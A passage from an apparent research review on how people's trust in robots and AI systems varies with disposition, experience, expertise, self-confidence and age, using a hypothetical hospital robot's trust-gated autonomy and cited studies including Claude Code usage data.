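The evidence for this separate route is not strong. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to nearly double the odds. A single estimate of accuracy also leaves out other parts of trust, such as how comfortable someone is with being vulnerable to the AI, so some of what looks like habit could be trust that the question didn't capture. The stakes were also low, at most a few pounds in bonus payments. Beltrão and colleagues say it is still uncertain how much disposition affects behaviour, and these results only partly reduce that uncertainty.

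### Does the effect fade?

In Hoff and Bashir's account, an operator's disposition to trust matters most before they have used the machine, which implies that its effect should fade with use. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The More You Know*, describe people's early assessment of a new technology as vague and quick to change, and say that it becomes more stable later. Gibson and colleagues summarise Merritt and Ilgen's study as showing that dispositional trust affected how trustworthy people found the automation before they used it but not after extended exposure.

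Miller and colleagues tracked the change in stages. Their 28 participants met TIAGo, a humanoid household robot, for the first time and rated their trust in it after a short demonstration. The robot then drove towards them twice. Each time, they said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable, and then rated their trust again. The table shows how these ratings correlated with what the participants had reported at the start.

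| Measured at the start | Trust before the first approach | Trust after the first approach | Trust after the second approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety at that moment | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| Negative attitudes towards robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |

The correlation with propensity to trust halves to 0.20 after the second approach and is no longer statistically significant. With 28 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the effect may have disappeared or may have weakened a little.

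Miller and colleagues found that propensity affected trust after the robot's first approach through initial trust. People with higher propensity trusted the robot more before it moved, and those who trusted it more before it moved trusted it more afterwards. On this account, the effect of propensity lasts as long as the effect of initial trust, which makes a quick disappearance less likely. Initial trust correlated at 0.79 with trust after the first approach and at 0.72 with trust after the second. If propensity acted only through initial trust, with which it correlated at 0.42, its correlation with later trust should have been about 0.33 (0.42 × 0.79) after the first approach and 0.30 (0.42 × 0.72) after the second. The observed correlations were 0.40 and 0.20, but the sample is too small to tell whether they really differ from the expected values.

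Participants with a higher propensity to trust felt less anxious about the robot, which partly explained their higher initial trust. The link between anxiety and trust weakened as the robot came and went without incident, which may be one way the effect of propensity wears off.

Negative attitudes towards robots, such as unease at the thought of robots with emotions, predicted trust at least as well at the end as at the beginning. They hardly correlated with propensity to trust (−0.12), so they are a different characteristic of the person. Even if the influence of propensity fades, the influence of other characteristics may not, and some people's trust stays low whatever the machine does.

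Gibson and colleagues found that propensity affected trust later in the interaction. Students in their experiment lent money over six rounds to a partner that ran through a virtual maze collecting more. The partner paid back what it had promised for three rounds, then paid back less in the next two. Propensity had no reliable effect on how much students trusted their partner at the start. But when the partner first broke its promise, trust fell by about 1.1 points on average, and it fell by about half a point less for each extra point of propensity.

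This is nearly the opposite of fading, since disposition made no clear difference until there was bad news to interpret. But the evidence is weak. The result only just reached significance in a small sample, and the propensity scale measured trust in people, not machines. The story also relied largely on a broken promise, whereas most robots fail by making mistakes, such as a medicine robot taking a wrong turn.

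The two patterns are compatible. Propensity to trust could set an operator's initial trust, lose influence while the machine performs as expected, and regain it when the operator has to explain a failure. None of these experiments can show how propensity's influence changes over months, because Miller and colleagues' sessions lasted an hour at most and Biswas and colleagues' participants saw thirty answers.

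### New operators and new systems

If the effect does fade, a trust gate distorts the allocation of autonomy most when the operator or the system is new. Suppose that new operators rate the hospital's robot at 70 on average and the threshold is still 65. If propensity moves trust ratings as much as it moved estimates of accuracy in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, an operator one point below average on the propensity scale would rate the robot at about 62 before it had done anything, which is too low to open the gate.

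Propensity to trust matters more when a hospital's operators often have to start afresh with a robot. If the same five people supervise the same robot on a ward for years, the early period is a small part of that time. A ward that relies on agency staff may always be in the early period because its operators keep changing. Replacing the robot would return every operator to that period. Giving the old robot a new job might partly do the same, since Biswas and colleagues found that propensity was still related to first estimates when they averaged over new tasks with a familiar AI.

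A hospital that tries out the gate with experienced staff could therefore miss the problem. Their trust would mostly follow the robot's record, so the gate would seem to respond to reliability until the first new supervisor arrived. If Gibson and colleagues' result holds for machines that make unintentional errors, even a trial with experienced staff would have to include some failures. Otherwise the hospital wouldn't find out that, just after the robot starts to go wrong, the gate stays open longest under the most trusting operators.

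## How people differ in updating trust

Two operators who start with the same trust in a robot can end up with very different levels of trust after watching it. The half steps that Biswas and colleagues found are an average, which could also come from a mix of people who follow the evidence fully and people who ignore it. However, the slopes they calculated for each participant confirmed that cautious updating was the general pattern. Ten answers per task are still too few to show much about how one person's trust develops.

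To predict how Ben will respond to the robot's hundredth delivery, a designer needs a model with some parameters specific to Ben. Guo and Yang (2020) proposed such a model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, and later studies have reused it.

### The Beta model

In this model, trust depends on two running totals, one of good experience and one of bad. After s successes and f failures:

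trust = (a₀ + s × ws) / (a₀ + s × ws + b₀ + f × wf)

Trust runs from 0 to 1, so 0.8 corresponds to Anna's rating of 80. The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes how likely different values between 0 and 1 are. The formula gives the mean of this distribution, and the operator's actual ratings scatter around that mean.

The counts s and f come from the robot's record, while the other four quantities are traits of the operator. The weights ws and wf are how much each success and each failure counts for this person. The values a₀ and b₀ are the good and bad experience the operator seems to bring to the first delivery. Their proportion sets the starting trust, and the larger they are compared with ws and wf, the more deliveries it takes to change the operator's mind.

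Suppose Anna has a₀ = 3, b₀ = 1 and weights of 1. She starts at 3/4, or 0.75, as if she had already seen three good deliveries and one bad one. After ninety successes and ten failures, her trust is 93/104, or 0.89. Now consider two versions of Ben, who also starts at 0.75:

| | a₀ | b₀ | ws | wf | Trust after 90 successes and 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
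| Ben, if he is hard to persuade | 300 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Ben, if failures count triple | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

The two versions of Ben look almost the same after a hundred deliveries, but they have different futures. As the record grows, a₀ and b₀ matter less and less, and trust approaches a value that depends only on the weights and the robot's reliability r:

long-run trust = r × ws / (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf)

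If ws and wf are equal, this is r. If Ben is hard to persuade, his trust will therefore get close to 0.9 eventually, but if he counts each failure three times, it will stay around 0.75 however long he works with the robot.

Guo and Yang chose the Beta distribution because it reproduces three findings from earlier experiments: trust depends on its previous level, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it stabilizes with experience. Failures can have more effect even without a large wf. Anna weighs both outcomes equally, but because her trust starts at 0.75, she has more to lose than to gain. A success on the first delivery would raise her trust to 0.80, while a failure would lower it to 0.60.

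The same failure after a hundred deliveries would lower Anna's trust by less than one point out of a hundred. Such a small drop is reasonable as long as the robot's reliability stays the same. But if the robot developed a fault and began to fail every second delivery, the model predicts that her trust would stay above the hospital's threshold of 65 for about 170 more deliveries. Guo and Yang assume that reliability is constant, so their results don't show whether people really react this slowly when it changes.

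Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones with a joystick while checking the drones' pictures for threats. They had help from an automatic detector that was 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable, and they reported their trust after each of 100 trials. When the model was given a person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, its typical error was 0.072, or about 7 points out of 100.

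Two older models had errors of 0.101 and 0.139. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the less accurate one, Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo, because Guo and Yang removed the intervention data it normally uses. But both models update trust with a linear rule, and Guo and Yang suggest that this makes them miss how people's trust stabilizes.

### Three types of operator

The Beta model didn't fit everyone. Four of the 39 participants reported very low trust almost throughout, and other people's trust fluctuated in ways the model couldn't predict. Guo and Yang therefore used k-means clustering, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is close to the centre of their group. They grouped people by the model's prediction error and the average logarithm of each person's trust ratings. The logarithm exaggerates differences near zero, so it helps identify people who report almost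 no trust. Using more than three groups made little improvement.

Guo and Yang call people "Bayesian decision makers" if their trust follows the robot's record and settles down, "oscillators" if their trust keeps fluctuating, and "disbelievers" if their trust stays low. The term "Bayesian" is loose, because a person who counted failures three times as heavily as successes could belong to the first group, although someone using Bayes' theorem to estimate the robot's reliability would count them equally.

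Chung and Yang looked for the same types among users of a less reliable machine. Their 130 participants did 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with a threat detector that was right between 62 and 70 per cent of the time. Chung and Yang classified 91 people (70 per cent) as Bayesian decision makers, 25 (19 per cent) as disbelievers and 14 (11 per cent) as oscillators. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector's advice without checking it, which may have been reasonable because the detector was wrong about a third of the time.

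Chung and Yang found no significant link between a person's type and the detector's reliability (p = 0.673). This is only weak support for the idea that type depends on the person rather than the machine, because the least and most reliable detectors were only eight percentage points apart. Some of the 25 disbelievers might have responded differently to a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time.

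*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the three types among 45 people who searched 100 houses in a computer game. At each house, a drone recommended whether to send in an armoured robot before the soldier. Sending the robot protected the soldier from any threat inside but took about ten seconds. A recommendation counted as a success if following it gave a better immediate result than doing the opposite. The model's typical error was 0.127, well above the 0.072 in Guo and Yang's data.

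The disbelievers in this experiment had said beforehand that they expected less of automation than the other two groups, so their low trust partly predated the task. The difference between the groups in trust propensity was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Oscillators finished the task more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers, but Bhat and colleagues measured frustration only at the end, so we can't tell whether frustration made their trust swing or whether they were frustrated because the drone kept surprising them.

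The agreement between these three studies is weaker evidence than it seems. Yang worked on all of them, and Guo and Yang, like Bhat and colleagues, grouped people by their average trust and by the model's prediction error. Grouping people this way tends to produce a group with low trust and a group that the model predicts badly, even if people vary continuously rather than falling into distinct types.

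The "oscillator" group also partly consists of people the model doesn't fit, who may not be erratic. The drones in Guo and Yang's experiment could miss a real threat or raise a false alarm, and the model treats both as failures. If a participant lost trust after every missed threat but didn't mind false alarms, their trust would seem to fall after some failures and not others. In the house search, someone who cared only about speed would disagree with the researchers about which recommendations had succeeded. A hospital could likewise misjudge Ben as erratic if he ignores late deliveries but takes wrong ones very seriously.

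### Evidence from another model

*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent check. Its 51 participants supervised a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. They could spread the swarm out to cover the ground faster or draw it in to detect survivors better. They reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. If they reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and asked about their trust.

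Williams and colleagues didn't count successes and failures. They used a rule of the form:

new trust = A × old trust + B × recent performance + constant

The rule uses one set of values when the swarm is doing well compared with its earlier record, and another when it is doing badly. A supervisor can therefore lose and regain trust at different speeds.

They sorted the supervisors by their two values of A, again with k-means, and chose three groups because any more would have left some people in a group of their own. In the largest group, 59 per cent of the supervisors, the two values were about the same in good times and bad. Another 33 per cent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, and 8 per cent were "optimistic", the reverse.

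The three types differ between the studies. A pessimistic supervisor may have plenty of trust until something goes wrong, whereas a disbeliever has little from the start. None of Williams and colleagues' groups corresponds to the oscillators. The only findings common to the studies are that most people respond in a fairly balanced way and that a sizeable minority is harder to win over. The number of types and the boundaries between them seem to depend on the method.

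Even the labels are only rough descriptions. In the rule that Williams and colleagues fitted to the pessimistic group, B is negative, so better performance slightly lowers the predicted trust. It seems unlikely that a third of supervisors really react like that. More probably, the data weren't sufficient to estimate B precisely, or the measure of performance left out something that these people were responding to.

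It is also unclear how far a person's way of updating is a fixed trait. Each supervisor did two full sessions, and Williams and colleagues think that some of them responded differently in the second. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* reports similar patterns in a space-related task in which people rated their trust every 30 seconds. In one example trust swung across 76 per cent of the scale, in another it stayed within 15 per cent, and in a third it drifted slowly across 32 per cent. These examples describe particular trials, and one person could show different patterns on different occasions.

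### What the types would mean for a threshold

The averages for Chung and Yang's groups show how large the differences between operators can be:

| | a₀ | b₀ | ws | wf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Bayesian decision maker | 231.93 | 128.35 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| Average disbeliever | 71.78 | 335.22 | 0.43 | 6.48 |

Suppose both watch a detector that is right 66 times in 100, about the middle of the range in the experiment. For the average Bayesian decision maker:

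trust = (231.93 + 66 × 2.21) / (231.93 + 66 × 2.21 + 128.35 + 34 × 1.88) = 377.79 / 570.06 = 0.66

For the average disbeliever:

trust = (71.78 + 66 × 0.43) / (71.78 + 66 × 0.43 + 335.22 + 34 × 6.48) = 100.16 / 655.70 = 0.15

The same calculation for other records gives:

| Record | Average Bayesian decision maker | Average disbeliever |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 21 successes in 100 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
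| 66 successes in 100 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 90 successes in 100 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 100 successes in 100 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

If a gate let a machine act alone only when the operator's trust was above 0.5, the average disbeliever would keep it closed after a hundred straight successes and open it only after 613. The average Bayesian decision maker would let the machine act alone from the start, and would still do so after it had been right in only 21 of a hundred trials, when trust would be just above 0.50. Depending on the operator, the gate could therefore give more autonomy to a machine that is usually wrong than to one that has never failed.

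The gap comes partly from the two operators' starting values and partly from how they weigh successes and failures. If the average disbeliever had the same a₀ and b₀ as the average Bayesian decision maker but kept their own weights, their trust after 66 successes would be 0.43 instead of 0.15. If they had the Bayesian's weights but kept their own starting values, it would be 0.35. Neither change alone would raise trust enough to open the gate. So raising the disbeliever's initial trust to other operators' level in an orientation session would not be enough, because each failure would still count about fifteen times as much as a success.

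Guo and Yang found that wf was generally larger than ws, but it is slightly smaller for Chung and Yang's average Bayesian decision maker. A failure on the first trial would still lower that person's trust by more than a success would raise it (0.33 points out of 100, compared with 0.22), because that person, like Anna, has more trust to lose than to gain.

The first limit of these numbers is that group averages can misrepresent individuals, especially in this model. Multiplying all four parameters by ten doesn't change the predicted trust and only makes the ratings scatter less around it. People who rate very steadily therefore tend to get large values for all four parameters, which gives them more influence on the averages. A typical disbeliever's parameters might be in quite different proportions from those in the table.

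The machine's reliability in the experiment also stayed between 62 and 70 per cent, so the table's figures for 21, 90 and 100 successes are extrapolations. A disbeliever who saw a hundred correct answers in a row might well decide that this was a different sort of machine and start to trust it, which the formula doesn't allow for.

The calculation also supposes that both operators see all hundred outcomes, although a closed gate might show the disbeliever far fewer.

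The difference between operators is still large within the range that Chung and Yang tested, where no extrapolation is needed. Going from 62 to 70 successes in 100 raises trust from 0.65 to 0.68 for the average Bayesian decision maker and from 0.14 to 0.16 for the average disbeliever. These increases of two or three points are much smaller than the gap of about fifty points between the two operators.

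### Sensitivity to reliability

In those last figures, the disbeliever also responds less to a change in reliability. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso (2015) studied this kind of difference directly in *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*. They measured how trustworthy each of 225 people expected automation to be, and had them search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid whose reliability varied.

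People with high expectations of the aid adjusted their trust to changes in its reliability more closely than other people did, both when the aid got better and when it got worse. If Anna is like these participants, her ratings are higher than Ben's and also contain more information about the robot.

The difference seems to depend on what people blame for an error. In an earlier version of the work with 176 participants, *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*, Pop (2013) attributed it to operators with high expectations blaming errors on the situation rather than on the automation. Someone who thinks the aid missed a knife because the bag was badly packed learns something about when the aid works, while someone who thinks the aid is no good has less reason to notice when it improves. Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso then manipulated what participants saw as the cause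 of the errors, and the difference between people with high and low expectations disappeared.

That makes sensitivity look less like a fixed trait than the Beta model's parameters suggest. Ben may update slowly because of how he explains the robot's mistakes, and the hospital could perhaps change that by telling him the robot got lost because someone had parked a bed in the corridor. The explanation would have to be true, because blaming the bed when the robot's map was wrong would make Ben's trust less accurate.

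The Beta model has no single parameter for how strongly an operator's trust responds to reliability. Over most of the range, the average disbeliever's trust responds less than the average Bayesian decision maker's, but between 90 and 100 successes it rises by 0.039, compared with 0.034 for the Bayesian. How sensitive an operator looks therefore depends on which machines we compare.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) separates level from sensitivity more cleanly, for people who learn how to interpret the confidence that an AI system displays. Its model has an intercept for baseline trust and a slope for how strongly the person responds to the displayed confidence:

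log-odds of the person's judgement = intercept + slope × log-odds of the displayed confidence

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). People with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 take the displayed confidence at face value, and people with a slope of 0 ignore it. After each trial, the intercept and slope change in response to the error, at separate rates that also depend on whether the error was positive or negative. Two people who start with the same intercept and slope can therefore learn differently if their rates differ.

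Under this formula, we can't tell from a single rating whether a person's judgement differs from the displayed confidence because of their slope or their intercept. Suppose the AI displays 90 per cent confidence and two people both judge it 75 per cent likely to be right. One has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, while the other has an intercept of about −1.1 and a slope of 1. If the displayed confidence drops to 60 per cent, the first person's judgement falls to 55 per cent and the second person's to 33 per cent. On the formula's scale, the first person responds half as strongly to changes in displayed confidence, while the second responds fully but lowers every judgement by the same amount.

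Operators therefore differ in slope as well as level, so a single offset can't describe them. Suppose that Anna and Ben again rate the hospital's 90 per cent reliable robot at 80 and 60, but Anna is now much more sensitive to reliability than Ben. She rates the 75 per cent reliable robot at 50, and he rates it at 56. With the threshold at 65, autonomy depends on reliability on Anna's days, when only the better robot works alone, but neither robot works alone on Ben's.

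If the hospital corrected the ratings by the offsets it had measured with the better robot, it would subtract ten points from Anna's ratings and add ten to Ben's. Both corrected ratings would be 70 for that robot, but for the worse robot Anna's would be 40 and Ben's would be 66. The correction would therefore let the worse robot work alone under Ben, whose wariness had previously kept both robots from doing so.

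## Expertise, experience and self-confidence

Correcting Ben's ratings for his offset treats his lower trust as an error. But if he trusts the robot less because he knows, as a pharmacist, what mistakes it is likely to make, raising his ratings to the average operator's level would hide that information.

"Expertise" can mean skill at the task, familiarity with a particular system or general knowledge of AI, and a person can have any one without the others. Ben can tell apart two drugs with similar packaging but may be new to the robot. Anna may have supervised it for years without knowing what is in the boxes. The engineer who maintains its software may know neither the drugs nor the wards. One kind of expertise can raise trust while another lowers it, and even the same kind doesn't always have the same effect.

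### Skill at the task

We might expect people who are good at a job to be less inclined to trust a machine that does it. In *Understanding reliance on automation* (Sanchez, Rogers and colleagues, 2014), 60 younger and 60 older adults operated a simulated combine harvester with an imperfect automatic aid for detecting obstacles. People with experience of driving farm vehicles were more reluctant to rely on the alarms than people with little or none, according to a summary in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022). This reluctance may have been good judgement, since the aid made mistakes, or the experienced drivers may just have preferred to look for themselves.

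Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux did not find the same reluctance among recruiters, although they had expected to. They gave 694 French professionals a job advertisement and two short CVs, one of which fitted the job much better. Some participants saw no recommendation. The others saw one from the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm, which favoured either the better or the worse candidate. Participants then rated their trust in the recommendation on a nine-point scale. Their expertise, measured by years of recruiting and the number of applications they screened, made no detectable difference to their trust in the algorithm.

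*Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers' Visual and Driving Behaviors* also reports a null result from a driving simulator, where collision warnings reduced near-collisions by 64.5 per cent and helped novice and experienced drivers about equally. The experiment was small, though, and drivers can benefit equally from a warning without trusting it equally.

Skilled users delegate more to AI systems that write software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a tool in which the company's AI model Claude writes and runs programs. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale. Claude typically took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert.

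Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of work experts do. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale added only 9 per cent more actions. That makes about 41 per cent over the four steps from novice to expert, compared with 140 per cent in the raw figures. The expertise rating is also partly circular, because it depends on how precise users' instructions are, and precise instructions can keep the tool working for longer.

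Experts may also have handed over more work without trusting Claude more, because they knew what to ask for and how to check the work. Among comparable sessions, 15 per cent of those rated novice ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 28 to 33 per cent of those rated intermediate or higher. A gate that gave Claude the same freedom under every user would not account for this difference in how well users direct it.

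The contrast with the combine harvester may arise because an obstacle alarm duplicates something a good driver can already do, whereas a coding tool carries out work that the expert has planned. Ben's pharmacy training could affect his trust either way, depending on whether he sees the robot as checking drugs or only carrying them.

### Familiarity with the system

Operators who are familiar with a system have seen more of its successes and failures, so familiarity should raise trust in a good system and lower it in a bad one. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 studies and includes examples of both. Successful personal experience was among the main influences on trust in a Dutch study of obstetric professionals, while bad past experiences were among the main influences in a study of community health centres in Ontario.

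Experience with other machines also affects trust. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters who had already used algorithmic tools at work trusted the algorithm's recommendation about a quarter of a point less than those who hadn't, after controlling for expertise, personality and propensity to trust automation. The researchers had invented the company behind the algorithm, so nobody could have used it before, and those with experience of such tools had probably formed their opinion on other products.

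Experienced users of Claude Code tend to give it more autonomy than new users do. When Anthropic studied the tool in early 2026, it asked for approval of every action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, reports that users did this more often the longer they had held an account. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among experienced ones, according to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*.

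Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests that trust built up steadily, but adds that some users may just have been setting up the product the way they like it. People who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it, which would leave the more trusting users among the older accounts. And later sessions may have gone better because Claude had improved. The figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

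Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had probably stopped checking each step in advance and started intervening when they saw a problem. A trust estimate based on approvals would rise with experience, while one based on interruptions would fall.

Approvals are a weak sign of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the tool's requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit. Since an automatic mode is now the default on several plans, many users can give Claude more autonomy without deciding to.

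### General knowledge of AI

Biswas and colleagues measured participants' AI literacy with a questionnaire before three online tasks. Each extra point on the literacy scale was associated with an initial estimate of the AI's accuracy that was about 2.3 points higher, even among people with the same propensity to trust automation. But literacy had no reliable effect on whether participants let the AI answer.

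The more literate participants had higher expectations of this AI, but there is no evidence that literacy made those expectations more accurate. The researchers had scripted the AI's answers, so participants couldn't have used knowledge of how AI systems work to predict which ones would be wrong.

Mertz and colleagues treat literacy as a way to foster trust, but their review includes a study in which explanations did not improve laboratory staff's trust in a decision aid. The review's 40 studies are also hard to combine because only 15 define trust explicitly, and no two use the same definition.

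*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of AI systems. At the hospital, such a standard would have to cover this robot's limits, because a general course on AI might make supervisors expect more of the robot without helping them see when it is about to fail.

### Self-confidence as the rival of trust

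Saeidi and Wang's scheme weighs trust in the robot against the operator's self-confidence. The idea goes back to a 1994 model by Lee and Moray, which Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, write as:

automatic share = φ × previous automatic share + A₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + A₂ × individual bias + random variation

The automatic share is the percentage of the work the operator leaves to the machine. The weight φ represents how far operators stick to what they did before, and individual bias is an operator's leaning towards manual control.

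The hospital's gate uses only the trust rating. Suppose a new supervisor rates her trust in the robot at 60 and her confidence in steering it herself at 40, while Anna's ratings are 80 and 60. The difference is 20 for both, so under the model they have equal reason to hand over the job. But the new supervisor's trust is below the threshold of 65, so she has to steer the robot herself, even though she trusts it more than her own steering.

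Biswas and colleagues' results support the idea that self-confidence counteracts trust in the AI. Among people who believed the AI was equally accurate, rating their own confidence ten points higher lowered the odds of letting the AI answer by about 14 per cent. That nearly cancels the effect of rating the AI's accuracy ten points higher. However, participants' confidence made no detectable difference before they had tried a task.

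Williams, Yuh and Jain tested whether subtracting self-confidence from trust is enough to predict what people do. They had 340 Americans play ten rounds of an online game, steering a penguin past obstacles. Before each round, players chose whether to switch on an "automation assistant", which only changed their mouse's sensitivity. After each round, they rated their trust in the assistant and their confidence in themselves.

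The researchers then fitted a model in which trust and self-confidence are hidden, each is either high or low, and each can affect how the other changes. It gives these probabilities that a player uses the assistant:

| | Low self-confidence | High self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 51% | 10% |
| High trust | about 50% | 89% |

In the model, people rely on the assistant most when their trust in it and their self-confidence are both high. People with low self-confidence use it about half the time, whatever their level of trust. If trust and self-confidence simply competed, reliance would be highest when trust was high and self-confidence was low.

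The researchers compared the model with the subtraction rule by how often each gave a higher score to a round in which someone used the assistant than to one in which they didn't. Subtraction achieved 0.58 and the model 0.72, while guessing would achieve 0.5. Part of the model's advantage comes from having 152 parameters fitted to these same players, but subtraction did poorly even without that comparison.

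If the table is right, a trust estimator based on behaviour would work much better for confident operators. When a confident player switches the assistant on, the odds of high trust over low trust rise almost ninefold, whereas the same choice by an unconfident player hardly changes those odds. The model also puts 61 per cent of players in the low-confidence state at the start, when a gate most needs information about a new operator.

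The left-hand column is less certain than the right. Williams, Yuh and Jain chose which hidden state to call "high trust" based on which had more reliance, but for unconfident players, reliance was almost equal in the two states. Moreover, in the players' own ratings, high trust went with high reliance.

Self-confidence and trust can also rise together. In those ratings, a self-confidence rating ten points higher went with a trust rating about 3.4 points higher, after allowing for how the round had gone and whether the assistant was on. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux found that recruiters who thought themselves more competent trusted the algorithm more. These recruiters also trusted the human expert's recommendation more, so perhaps some people give higher ratings to everything, including their own competence.

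A self-confident operator may rate the robot highly and still take over by hand. A gate based on ratings would then give the robot more autonomy than one based on interventions.

### Telling knowledge from wariness

To find out whether Ben's low trust reflects knowledge, the hospital has to ask whether his trust is lower when the robot is about to fail. Suppose that, of its hundred deliveries, twenty contain drugs that are easy to confuse, and that Anna and Ben now rate their trust before each delivery:

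| | 80 routine deliveries | 20 easily confused drugs | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deliveries | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Anna's trust | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Ben's trust, if he knows the robot's weakness | 66 | 36 | 60 |
| Ben's trust, if he is wary of all machines | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The two versions of Ben have the same average trust. With a threshold of 65 for each delivery, the knowledgeable Ben lets the robot work alone on the routine deliveries, where it makes two mistakes, and supervises the rest. Anna lets it do every delivery alone, including those where it makes the other eight mistakes. The wary Ben never lets it work alone.

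The test compares each person's average trust before successes with their average trust before failures. These averages are 62 and 42 for the knowledgeable Ben, but equal for Anna and the wary Ben. Adding a constant to someone's ratings doesn't affect the result, so the test measures how informative the ratings are, regardless of how high or low they are overall.

Even Ben, who is knowledgeable, rates his trust at only 66 for routine deliveries, although the robot gets 97.5 per cent of them right. An expert who knows where a system fails can still trust it too little everywhere else.

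There is little direct evidence on whether experts pass this test. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux mention an experiment in which people with industry expertise relied less than other people on an AI assistant when its output was wrong. These experts would pass if they relied on the assistant as much as other people did when it was right.

In Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux's study, 55 per cent of recruiters ranked the weaker candidate first when the algorithm recommended that candidate, compared with 36 per cent of recruiters who saw no recommendation. More expert recruiters were somewhat more likely to follow the wrong advice. So were those who thought their own assessment better than the algorithm's, which is the opposite of what would be expected if recruiters simply followed whichever they trusted more, the algorithm or themselves. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that participants may have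 assumed the algorithm had detected something they had missed.

The result for expertise is uncertain because it is only just significant and the paper gives the sample size as 156 in one place and 287 in another. It also concerns reliance, not trust. Trust in the algorithm was about 0.13 points lower after wrong advice than after right advice, which could easily be due to chance, and the analysis doesn't compare this difference between experts and novices.

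Doctors are experts too, and *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes them trusting automation both too little and too much. Clinicians override many medication warnings because they see so many unhelpful ones, and research has linked these overrides to a higher risk of prescribing errors. Clinicians who ignored only the useless warnings would be showing knowledge, but ignoring important ones as well shows only low trust. Radiologists, on the other hand, can read scans less well when they rely too heavily on software that marks suspicious areas.

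Low expectations of automation aren't a sign of expertise either. In Pop, Shrewsbury and Durso's luggage-screening experiment, trust followed the automation's reliability more closely in people who had high expectations of it.

There is still a reason to expect skilled people to do better on the test. Mertz and colleagues' review includes interviews with ear, nose and throat doctors, who said that a trustworthy AI would agree with their own clinical judgement. Suppose a doctor is right with probability q and an AI with probability r, both answer yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

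agreement = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r)

A specialist doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time will agree with a 90 per cent reliable AI in 86 per cent of cases and with a 75 per cent reliable one in 72.5 per cent. For a novice who is right 70 per cent of the time, the figures are 66 and 60 per cent. If both doctors base their trust on how often the AI agrees with them, the specialist's trust will respond more than twice as strongly to the difference between the systems. The specialist will also trust both systems more than the novice does, so experts do not necessarily have low trust.

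If the specialist judges the AI by whether it agrees with her, she will count it against the AI when she is wrong and it is right, which is when she needs it most. The hospital therefore needs an independent record of what the robot got right, rather than Ben's own judgement of which deliveries failed. It can then compare that record with ratings Ben gave before he knew the outcome. If the robot is 90 per cent reliable, a hundred deliveries will provide only about ten failures for this comparison. A more reliable robot will fail less often, so it will take longer to find out whether Ben's doubts are justified.

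## Age and culture

A hospital that can't wait a hundred deliveries to learn Ben's offset might try to predict it from facts it already has, such as his age or the country he grew up in. But groups can differ in their average trust, in how strongly their trust responds to reliability, or only in how their members fill in a rating scale.

### Age

Pak, Rovira and colleagues, in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, compared 59 students, 53 cadets at the US Military Academy and 36 adults aged about 70. Everyone read the same 16 short stories about consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The technology worked in half of the stories and failed in the rest. In one story, a pacemaker adjusts to its owner's activity for six months without trouble. In another, a weather radio warns of a storm 500 miles away. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they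 agreed that the person in it should trust the technology.

| | Technology that worked | Technology that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Cadets | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Older adults | 5.0 | 4.9 |

Only the students trusted the working technology significantly more than the failing technology. Averaged over all the stories, older adults trusted the technology more than students did (5.0 against 4.6), but they trusted the working technology less and the failing technology more. If autonomy were granted at trust ratings above 4, students would grant it only to the working technology, while the average cadet and the average older adult would grant it to both.

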